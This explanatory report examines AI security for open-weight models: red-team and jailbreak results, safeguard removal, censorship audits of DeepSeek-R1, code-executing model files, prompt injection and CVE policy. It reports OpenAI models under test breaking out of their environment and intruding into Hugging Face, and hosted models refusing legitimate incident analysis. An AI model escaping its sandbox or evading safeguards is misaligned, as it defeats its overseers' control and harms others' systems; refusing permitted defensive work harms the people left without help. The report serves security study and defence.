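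Cisco reports in its summary that conversations succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single messages, though the figures for individual models give a range of about 1.7 to 8.5 times. Either way, a tester who sent only single messages would have badly underestimated how easily most of these models misbehave.

The details of the study warrant caution. Cisco sells this kind of testing, used its own product, and says the report is meant partly to show the value of such products. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked, which Cisco says may have produced errors in both directions. Cisco suggests that Gemma did well because Google emphasised safety, but Gemma was also far smaller than most of the other models, which may have affected the result. Because Cisco tested no closed models, the study cannot show that open-weight models are easier to manipulate.

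CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is more useful for judging what open-weight models can do. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps towards a working attack, compared with 57% for Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview.

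CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known tricks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks from the browser benchmark without stating such a purpose, so an attacker would only need to leave the purpose out.

CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Removing the safeguards may make little difference for hacking, since GLM-5.2 already complied with requests to build attacks, as did gpt-oss. Testing only the published version could be much more misleading for biology, where refusals hid much of what gpt-oss could do.

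Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because the model was so good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai worked with selected security partners during that time. Baptista and Chen report that the protections included screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work, but that critics say these are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

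CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The paper also reports tests at Anthropic, which showed that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, so its comparison deserves some caution, though CAISI's finding supports the claim about GLM-5.3's capability.

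A delay before publishing a model's weights gives outsiders a chance to test the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made its model Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline, which left Moonshot little time to act on anything the testers found.

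Closed models can provide an earlier warning of what open-weight models will be able to do. CAISI and the UK's AISI both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on at least some hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, defenders may have about half a year before an open-weight model can do it too.

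These advances also affect the comparison that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues could say that every model they had evaluated was well below the High level for hacking. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, a new model with the same hacking ability would pose little marginal risk, even though it would have alarmed testers a year earlier.

### Weaknesses that closed models share

One objection is that closed models have many of the same weaknesses. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers found a way to make OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Some companies also let customers train closed models further through an online service, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have used such services to weaken safeguards. Closed models could also contain backdoors,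 and outsiders cannot inspect their weights for signs of them.

Skilled attackers get past defences in general. Chang and colleagues cite research by Milad Nasr and others on 12 defences for language models. Fixed attacks often had success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On this evidence, testers should use adaptive attacks on every model, open or closed.

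The objection is weaker for what happens after a test. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI reported the problem with GPT-5.5, although a configuration error prevented AISI from checking that the final version worked. Anthropic invites outside researchers to report ways around the hacking safeguards of its closed model Fable 5. Both companies can keep changing the safeguards on a model that is already in use. A developer that publishes weights cannot recall the copies, so it has to find serious problems before release.

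Manipulation through prompts is a problem for all language models, so the strongest argument for separate tests concerns modification. Anyone who downloads open weights can modify them in private, which makes testing under modification far more important for them than for closed models.

### Modifications that nobody tried

A harder objection is that no set of tests can cover everything an attacker might do. Even with one ordinary method of further training, an attacker can vary many things, such as the data, the number of steps and how strongly each step changes the weights. Casper and colleagues report that a safeguard can survive some of these attacks and fail against others. Researchers have mostly studied further training, and have done much less work on compression, merging or planting backdoors.

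An attacker may not need to change the weights. A model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers. Testers who gave the model no documents or web browser would have missed this.

A successful attack by testers is therefore more conclusive than a failed one. If testers make a model dangerous on a modest budget, others can probably do the same, but testers who fail may have chosen the wrong method or stopped too early. The gpt-oss tests are good evidence about one kind of attacker using the methods available in 2025, but they become less informative as those methods improve.

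Supporters can reply that fuzzing has the same limitation, and programmers still find it worthwhile. But fuzzing is easy to repeat, while testing under modification means training each model again. A hub that scans every uploaded file for malware cannot practically retrain every model it hosts. Any company that trains a model further also creates a version that nobody else has tested.

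## The view that public access makes AI software safer

No developer or government can test every version that other people will make of a published model. Supporters of a third view want as many people as possible to be able to test the model. Chris Wright, chief technology officer of Red Hat, compares open models to Linux, an open-source operating system that many companies once considered too risky and that now runs much of their computing. He argues that outsiders find flaws that would stay hidden in a closed product.

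Red Hat sells open-source software, but several research groups with no such stake have used public access to study DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this open-weight model in January 2025.

### Inspecting code and weights

The case for inspection is simplest for code. The researcher in the Quillserve example found the flaw by reading the code, which she could not have done with a closed product. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, but a tester who has them can run the model without any surrounding software and see which behaviour comes from the model itself.

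Testers of a hosted model often cannot test it without its filters. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's hosted model o3-mini. But a safeguard rejected 44.8% of the test inputs, apparently before they reached o3-mini, so the researchers could not see how the model would have responded. The result is better evidence of what users of each model would receive than of which model is safer without its filters.

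The security company CrowdStrike avoided this problem by running R1's weights directly instead of using DeepSeek's app or online service. Its report *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. The testers could read the model's reasoning and saw that it would plan the program in detail before replying that it could not help. There was no outside filter, so the refusals had to come from the weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that R1 still avoided political questions when people ran it on their own machines.

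Other groups have changed the weights to study this behaviour. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes one project that looked for the parameters most associated with censorship and removed them. The project reported that the resulting model answered political questions and kept most of its other abilities. With a closed model, outsiders cannot reliably distinguish the model's own behaviour from the effects of filtering.

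### Testing without permission

A researcher who tests a hosted model needs an account and has to follow the provider's terms. Security tests often look like attacks, so the provider may block them or close the account. A researcher who downloads the weights can test them without anyone's approval, even if the developer would rather the test didn't happen.

Naseh and colleagues' study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1 is an example. They drew up a list of sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on these topics from Twitter and Reddit, and had a language model write more. They discarded any question that one of three other models flagged as unsafe, because they wanted to find censorship particular to R1. About 10,030 of the remaining questions triggered this censorship. DeepSeek has to follow Chinese rules on political content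 and had little reason to invite such a study.

Free access also lets researchers find problems that affect more than one model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, another model from the same company. The researchers also had R1 write prompts to get past safeguards, and these worked on R1 and on models from Google and Meta. Developers at those companies could learn from the result, and so could attackers.

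Testing can be expensive even when it doesn't require permission. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, and running the model requires several graphics processors. CrowdStrike also tested a version with about a tenth as many parameters and got similar, often more extreme, results. A small university group could run that version, but it would have to check its findings on the full model before drawing conclusions about that model.

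### Repeating a test on the same version

The provider of a hosted model can replace it at any time, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If a second tester then gets a different result, she may not know whether the first tester made a mistake or the model changed. Downloaded weights stay the same, and two testers can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file.

CrowdStrike's main finding is well suited to replication. Its researchers gave 50 coding tasks to R1 and added irrelevant details about who the code was for. They tried 121 wordings and sent each prompt five times, because a model's answers vary even when its weights are fixed. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without the added details and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

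Each wording produced 250 responses, so the difference is about 20 programs. With 121 wordings, a few would probably stand out by chance. But CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several politically sensitive terms, which are harder to attribute to chance. Another language model graded the code, with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also graded.

Anyone who doubts the finding can download R1 and test it themselves. They would have to write their own tasks, though, because CrowdStrike listed its wordings (with most company names removed) but described the tasks only by category. Testers who want others to check their work need to publish their prompts and settings as well as the model's name.

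Fixed weights also help researchers investigate why studies disagree. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censored answers came with no reasoning, whereas CrowdStrike saw detailed reasoning followed by a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of 99 censored topics, found that R1's reasoning usually included sensitive terms that its final answer left out. The prompts or the way each group ran the model may explain the difference. Researchers can test this by running one group's prompts with another group's settings on the same weights.

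### Using an open model during an attack

Defenders can also use an open-weight model on their own machines and under their own rules. The best-known example is from July 2026, when an intruder entered Hugging Face's systems through the software that processes datasets.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

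Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and its staff used the model to reconstruct the order of events, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data or credentials left its systems. According to a later account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), about 17,600 actions were recovered, and open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, helped decipher most of the intruder's encrypted code.

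The intruder was a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) said that it had been testing the models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced, and that the models had broken out of the test environment to look for the answers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

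The case is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct legitimate defence, and that GLM-5.2 was capable enough for this investigation. It does not show that GLM-5.2 was better at the work than the hosted models would have been, because their safeguards stopped them from doing it. Hugging Face also had AI engineers and powerful servers, which a hospital or small company might not have. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, although it stresses that the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The case concerns the use of GLM-5.2 as an investigator's tool, so it is not evidence that publishing a model's weights makes that model harder to attack.

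Hosted models could also become more useful to defenders without anyone publishing their weights. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with fewer refusals, and Anthropic has a similar one. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology services company WWT, reports that some applicants are approved within a business day. It advises companies to apply before an incident, partly because some malware now contains text meant to trigger refusals.

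With vetted access, a company would still have to send attack data to an outside provider, which could withdraw the access. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, recommends in a post for the training organisation SANS that companies test a capable open-weight model before they need one. A company that can afford both vetted access and an open-weight model has little reason to choose between them.

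### US policy on open weights

The US government considered these arguments before the Hugging Face incident. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, studied the risks and benefits of publishing model weights. *Public Safety*, a chapter of its report, concluded that open weights could strengthen cyber defence, allow more people to do safety research and make outside audits easier. The chapter also noted that companies could use open models on sensitive data without sending the data to anyone else, as Hugging Face later did.

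NTIA also warned that users could remove safeguards and that nobody could reverse a release. It considered the added risk from hacking uncertain and thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and similar deception. That judgement is now out of date, since GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help.

The Trump administration has since sent mixed signals about open models. In July 2026, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. In early August, the administration showed AI companies a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework reportedly exempted open-weight models made by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that open-weight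 models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

In October the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models, though Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes narrower restrictions, including procurement bans. The question remains open, and in December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

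The reported exemption keeps open models easy to release. Oddly, though, the government would test closed models, which their developers can still correct after release, but not open models, which nobody can recall.

### Weights without training data

One objection to the case for openness is that most developers publish too little for others to check their software thoroughly. CISA noted in 2024 that weights without training data allow only limited checking. NTIA found that most useful testing requires access to weights, but that more exhaustive testing requires more than the weights.

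In CrowdStrike's study of R1, for example, the researchers could measure the rise in vulnerable code but did not have enough information to explain it. They thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code for certain groups. They guessed that political training had taught the model to associate those groups with something negative, and that this association had affected the code it wrote. The training data and a record of the training would have helped them check.

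Supporters of openness can reply that a tester doesn't need to know the cause of a weakness to warn people about it. A company that reads the study can test R1 on its own tasks or choose another model. With most closed models, outsiders have neither the training data nor the weights. The reply is convincing for weaknesses that testers can provoke, but much less so for a backdoor, which they may never trigger and which the training data might have revealed. For backdoors, the objection supports more openness, of the kind that OLMo's developers practise.

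### Attackers have the same access

The other main objection is that attackers can use everything that testers and defenders can. A security consultant told Axios that in June 2026, a few weeks before Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

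In reply, an article from the think tank CEPA argues that policymakers should assume sophisticated attackers will get capable models whatever the rules are, and that restrictions therefore mainly affect defenders, who obey them. But the article concedes that restrictions may delay attackers. That delay could help defenders. Open-weight models already trail the best closed ones at hacking by about half a year, and defenders with access to the closed models could use that time to find and fix flaws. The argument is also weaker for unskilled attackers, who may be unable to get a capable model until someone publishes one.

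Whether public access makes AI software safer therefore depends largely on who acts on the flaws they find. An attacker who discovers a flaw in an inference engine can use it immediately, while a researcher's report protects nobody until deployers install a fix. CrowdStrike published its findings about R1's weights ten months after the model's release, and publication did not change the copies people had already downloaded.

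## What counts as a vulnerability in a model or a model file

Companies that use CVE records to decide what to fix can easily miss a problem that doesn't have one. CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet would be hard to describe in a CVE record, because R1 has no faulty line of code to point to and violates no obvious security policy.

People disagree about what counts as a vulnerability in model files as well as in model behaviour. With files, the harm is an ordinary security breach, and the disagreement is mostly about who is at fault.

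### Files that run code when someone opens them

Python programmers often save objects in a format called pickle, which PyTorch uses for models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. To rebuild a saved object, the interpreter imports the code that defines that kind of object and calls it with the saved values. The format lets the file specify which code to import so that it can handle new kinds of object that programmers define. This means that whoever writes the file chooses what the interpreter imports and calls. An attacker can choose a function that runs operating-system commands, and the commands run while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

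Safer formats limit what a file can make the loader do. A safetensors file contains nothing to import or call. GGUF files keep their contents in fixed fields, though an attacker can still exploit a flaw in the loader, as in llama.cpp. PyTorch's `weights_only` option keeps the pickle format but uses a restricted interpreter, which accepts tensors and a few simple data types and stops files from importing other code.

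PyTorch's security policy, in the copy distributed with version 2.6.0, ranks ways of loading model files by safety. Safetensors is the safest format but supports the fewest features. Weights-only loading is "secure to our knowledge", though it exposes much more code to attack. PyTorch's developers tell users never to load an untrusted file with the weights-only restriction turned off.

Weights-only loading can still be unsafe. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw that let a crafted file run commands even when the user had chosen weights-only loading. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes another flaw in the restricted interpreter used for this kind of loading. A crafted file could exploit it to corrupt memory and possibly run code.

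To use a model's weights, the user also needs the code that defines the model's structure. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that loading a model is still dangerous if this code comes from an untrustworthy source. A company that accepts only safetensors files can therefore still be at risk if it runs a stranger's Python script to use them.

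### The rule that models are programs

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, stores a complete model as a graph of operations that it runs. Some of these operations are so powerful that TensorFlow's developers tell users to assume an untrusted model can run any code. They therefore write in their security policy that "TensorFlow models are programs", and PyTorch's developers use almost the same words in theirs. Both projects advise running untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access.

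TensorFlow's developers list the uses they consider safe and accept a report as a vulnerability only if the problem arises in one of them. Opening a stranger's PNG image is on the list, so a flaw that let the image run code would count. The list excludes loading a stranger's model, which the developers see as similar to running a stranger's program. Few people would call it a flaw in the operating system if such a program deleted their files. If a model makes TensorFlow corrupt its own memory, the developers may treat that as a security issue only if an attacker could exploit it through a benign model of the kind people use in production. They ask reporters to demonstrate such an attack on one of the published models of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

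The rule also covers shared servers. If several customers run models on one server, the operator has to keep them apart, and TensorFlow's developers do not count a failure to do so as a vulnerability in TensorFlow. They also do not count it as a vulnerability if a model brings down the server by using up its resources.

The best argument for the rule is that a format able to describe any computation can also describe a harmful one, and developers who block harmful instructions one at a time will probably miss some. Under the rule, users are told to isolate the whole model, which protects them even against attacks nobody has thought of. The rule also saves maintainers from handling a separate report for each way a malicious model can do harm.

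The rule works only if users know about it. Someone who would never run a program from an unknown sender may readily load a model from a hub, because the hub presents it as something to download and use. TensorFlow's developers write that there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models. The rule leaves users to decide whom to trust, though they often have the least information.

Dependency scanners also miss a flaw that is left out of the CVE records. A project's own rule on this is not always final. Under the CVE Program's rules, if a flaw is already public and the responsible numbering authority declines to assign it a number, the organisation supervising that authority must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must have another authority assign the number.

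The CVE Program has also begun a six-month pilot for AI companies that use their models to find flaws. *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* tells them not to assign a CVE number if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. Either condition appears to be enough, so if a framework's developers declare untrusted models unsupported, the pilot might not record flaws that can be reached only through such models, even if many people load them.

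The rule seems reasonable for a format designed to carry code, if the documentation is clear and the user has to choose the dangerous option. It is a poor defence for a feature that developers present as safe.

### Six flaws in features presented as safe

Digregorio and colleagues compared five widely used frameworks: TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. Some of the frameworks' formats could hold a complete model but offered no protection against malicious code. Others were safer because they held only weights or could describe only certain kinds of model. ONNX, for example, allows only a limited set of approved operations, so it is harder to abuse but cannot express everything that scikit-learn can.

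Two formats were promoted as both complete and secure. Keras, which many people use to build TensorFlow models, had a setting called `safe_mode`. Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced for sharing scikit-learn models, listed any unfamiliar components in a file and asked the user to approve them. The researchers read the source code of both and found three previously unknown flaws in each. All six let a crafted model run code as it loaded.

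Both formats described the model in JSON, which is plain text and contains no executable code. But the JSON could name Python functions for the loader to find and call, so the loader's checks mattered more than the file format.

The three Keras flaws show how hard such checks are to get right. In the first, CVE-2025-1550, the loader barely checked which functions a file could name. Keras 3.9 restricted files to a list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers then found dangerous functions in those modules, including one that could switch off safe mode. After the developers added more checks, the researchers found that Keras ignored the `safe_mode` setting, without warning, when a file used its older HDF5 format.

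They reported this last flaw to Google's open-source security team, which marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" any longer, and suggested the setting might be poorly named. It added that the Keras developers might disagree. They did, and extended the protection to the older format in version 3.11.3. Google also assigned the flaw a CVE number, CVE-2025-9905. Its severity score is 7.3.

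Google's two decisions are compatible. Its security team doubted that safe mode could ever be reliable, which supports the rule that models are programs. But a user who turned on a setting called `safe_mode` had reason to expect protection, and Keras silently failed to provide it, which broke at least an implicit security policy. CVE-2025-32434 is similar, because PyTorch's developers had presented weights-only loading as the safer choice.

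The three flaws in Skops had higher severity scores, from 8.4 to 8.7. In two of them, the library checked different information from what it acted on, so a user could approve something harmless and get something else. In the third, a feature for writing a model's documentation fell back on a pickle-based loader without telling the user. The maintainers fixed all three, the third by requiring the user's explicit permission.

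Digregorio and colleagues also tested whether labels like "safe" affect people's judgement. They surveyed 62 people without revealing that the study was about security, and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Participants rated how comfortable they would be running short pieces of code that loaded a model. With `safe_mode` off, the average was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 people worried that the model might run malicious code. With it on, the average was 7.8, and only eight people worried. PyTorch's more neutrally named `weights_only` raised the average less, from 5.9 to 7.0.

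The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and their contacts. The safe setting was safer than the alternative, so people were right to feel somewhat more comfortable. But the drop from 44 to eight suggests that most of them thought the setting had dealt with the danger, even though the same researchers had found three ways around it. The name may not fully explain the difference between Keras and PyTorch, since the PyTorch example also required users to supply the model's code separately.

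### What a hub's scan can promise

Hubs can also protect users by scanning uploaded models, but of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues examined, only Hugging Face documented doing so. PyTorch Hub, another of the five, fetches code from a GitHub repository and runs it without any security check. According to figures that Digregorio and colleagues cite, the company Protect AI had scanned more than four million model versions on Hugging Face by April 2025 and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

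Researchers have got malicious files past these scanners. Most recently, the attacks in *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) evaded ten scanners and the checks of four hubs. The scanners also raise false alarms. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded harmless Keras models that contained a small piece of custom code, Hugging Face labelled them "Unsafe". Users who see many such warnings may start to ignore them.

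If a malware scanner misses one malicious file, that does not usually count as a vulnerability in the scanner. The CVE Program's rules exclude bypasses of "inherently imperfect" detection methods, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Labeling a scanned file "Safe" is a separate problem, because no scan can guarantee that. In the survey, 39 of the 53 people said that a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable loading a model. A label that listed which checks had run would give them a better idea of what they could rely on.

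### A documented feature that let an intruder in

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 started with a data file that did only what its format allows. HDF5 is a general format for scientific data, and its files can refer to data stored elsewhere instead of containing it. A laboratory might use this to avoid copying a huge set of measurements. The director of the HDF Group, the non-profit that maintains the format, explains what happened in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (Heber, 2026).

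The intruder, a group of OpenAI's models, uploaded valid HDF5 files containing references to files on Hugging Face's server. When Hugging Face's dataset service opened the uploads, it followed the references and returned the contents of the server's files to the intruder. One of the server's files held the service's environment variables, settings that often include passwords.

At this point the intruder could read files but not run commands. To run commands, the intruder used a separate flaw in how Hugging Face used templates, which are documents with blanks for a program to fill in. The service treated the intruder's text as template instructions, and so ran the intruder's code.

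The template flaw is clearly a vulnerability, but the HDF5 feature is harder to classify. Nobody had broken into the HDF5 software, the feature worked as documented, and Hugging Face solved the problem by changing its own service, without an update to HDF5. A strict reader of the documentation could conclude that HDF5 had no vulnerability and that Hugging Face had used it carelessly.

Heber thinks the incident revealed a gap between what HDF5 can do and what modern services assume when they open files from strangers. He advises such services to reject outside references unless they need them, and to give the program that reads the files very limited access. He also wants HDF5 to have a mode for untrusted files that refuses outside references by default.

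When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product, the CVE Program gives each of them its own number if that other product could have been used securely. If it could not, the program assigns a single number to the underlying problem. HDF5 can be used securely, so under this rule the fault lies with the service that opened the files. The same reasoning fits CVE-2025-47277, which was assigned to vLLM because PyTorch's developers considered the behaviour intentional.

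Such a rule makes clear who should fix the problem but does little to prevent the next case. A safer default would protect every service that accepts HDF5 files, so that each one doesn't have to discover the danger for itself.

### Prompt injection in an application

Problems with a model's behaviour fit the CVE system best when an application is involved. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a code comment. A database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes a CVE record for a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for developing software. The record lists three ranges of affected versions, the earliest from 16.0 to just before 17.6.5, so customers can check whether they need to update.

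This works because GitLab's developers control the program around the model. They can change how the program builds prompts, what information it passes to the model and what it lets the output do, even if the model is as easy to manipulate as before.

MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses now includes prompt injection as CWE-1427, which covers programs that build prompts from outside text without making that text harmless. According to the entry, which CIRCL reproduces, jailbreaking may have a different root cause. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. It usually comes from a user who wants the forbidden answer, whereas in prompt injection an outsider uses the model against the user.

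This difference matters more for open-weight models. A deployer who jailbreaks a copy on their own computer has not broken into anything, stolen any data or shut down anyone's service. What the deployer does next may harm other people, but the CVE system exists mainly to warn a product's owners about attacks on it.

### Jailbreaks without numbers

The *OpenAI CVE assignment policy* (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, invented answers and other content problems, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. The company generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, especially when users have to act, but not to flaws it can fix on its own servers. This makes sense for ChatGPT, whose users have nothing to install. But it leaves a gap for gpt-oss, because people run their own copies of the weights and the policy would still exclude a jailbreak of them.

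Other companies make similar distinctions. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors offered no way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies. It also found that prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases and jailbreaks in 27%. Since so few policies mentioned AI security, the last two figures probably describe only the vendors that had taken a position.

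CERT/CC has tried handling jailbreaks like ordinary software flaws. In March 2025 it began notifying vendors about two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on services from many companies, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The following month it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The note has a CERT/CC tracking number but no CVE identifier, and it lists no model versions.

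The usual vulnerability categories fitted poorly. CERT/CC names DeepSeek among the services affected by the first jailbreak, yet the vendor section of the same note lists it as "Not Affected". DeepSeek had replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not "an architectural-level vulnerability", although it promised to keep improving the model's protection. The other listed vendors have the status "Unknown". CERT/CC reported that various companies had changed their services, but the note does not show which versions still had the problem. The note did bring one weakness to the attention of many companies at once, which a report to a single developer would not have done.

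The CVE Program's rule about imperfect defences would probably exclude most jailbreaks. Refusal training reduces harmful answers without eliminating them, much as a malware scanner misses some malicious files. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If every model can be jailbroken, users learn little from a record stating that theirs can be.

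The rule's exception for fundamentally ineffective defences is hard to apply to open weights. If further training can easily remove a safeguard, one could call the safeguard fundamentally ineffective and assign it a vulnerability number, but the same argument would apply to nearly every open-weight model.

### NVIDIA's case for keeping models out

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most developed argument against giving CVEs to models. It proposes two tests. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find it and act on it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no.

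NVIDIA compares a manipulated model to a database in an SQL injection attack, where a badly written website passes an attacker's text to the database as a command. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the website. NVIDIA argues that an application which gives outsiders unrestricted access to a model is at fault in the same way. The CVE program's AI working group, which had drafted a playbook on when to assign CVE numbers, expressed a similar view to the CVE Board (2025), emphasising that most problems arise in applications and not in models.

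The comparison is imperfect because programmers have a dependable way to keep commands and data apart when they use a database, so a website that ignores it is clearly to blame. There is no equally dependable method for language models, which read instructions and data as the same stream of text. When one product is used inside another and there is no secure way to use the inner product, the CVE Program's rule is to assign a single CVE number to the underlying problem. Applied to prompt injection, this rule could place the vulnerability in the model.

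NVIDIA could answer that a model can be used securely if it has no access to anything an attacker would want. That is good advice for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but a coding agent needs such access to be useful.

Some weaknesses may also pass NVIDIA's second test. CrowdStrike measured the effect it found in R1 and could tell users how large it was. A company that writes software for Tibetan customers could then choose a different model or check R1's code more carefully. The weakness in R1 may still fail the first test, since all models sometimes write insecure code, but the finding is more specific than "models make mistakes". NVIDIA also publishes its own models, so it has an interest in keeping their weaknesses out of a public register.

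### Backdoored weights

NVIDIA makes one exception, for models that someone deliberately poisoned during training. Backdoored weights are a particular file that users can identify by its hash and remove, so users could act on a record of it. But NVIDIA thinks checking where a model came from would often work better.

The CVE Program's rules allow, but do not require, numbering authorities to treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to make it malicious. The authorities must not give CVE numbers to general-purpose code that was malicious from the start, because the database would otherwise fill with entries for ordinary viruses.

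If an attacker adds a backdoor to a copy of OLMo and uploads it under an official-looking name, the result resembles a tampered software package, and the fixed version is the original OLMo. If a company trains its own model with a backdoor from the start, no clean version exists, and it is unclear whether the model is a modified product or malware. Under either description, the practical advice is to stop using it.

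A CVE record for a backdoored model is harder to write when the model has derivatives. Products that share vulnerable code share a CVE number, but further training has changed the weights a derivative inherited, so the backdoor may have survived or faded. Someone would have to test each derivative before listing it as affected, and they would need to know the trigger. The CVE rules allow a record to mark a product's status as unknown, which would be accurate for most derivatives.

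### Scoring a weakness in behaviour

Even if a jailbreak had an identifier, it would need a different kind of severity score. CVSS scores are based on access to a system and damage to it, but a jailbreak that produces instructions for attacking somebody else's system does no damage to the machine the model runs on.

Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

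- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of hacking task it works for;
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

The total determines the level. If the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, scoring stops at 0. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

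Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, even though the model's behaviour is identical, because every scanner now detects the flaw. Unlike a CVSS base score, the rating depends on what other tools are available, so it could fall when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

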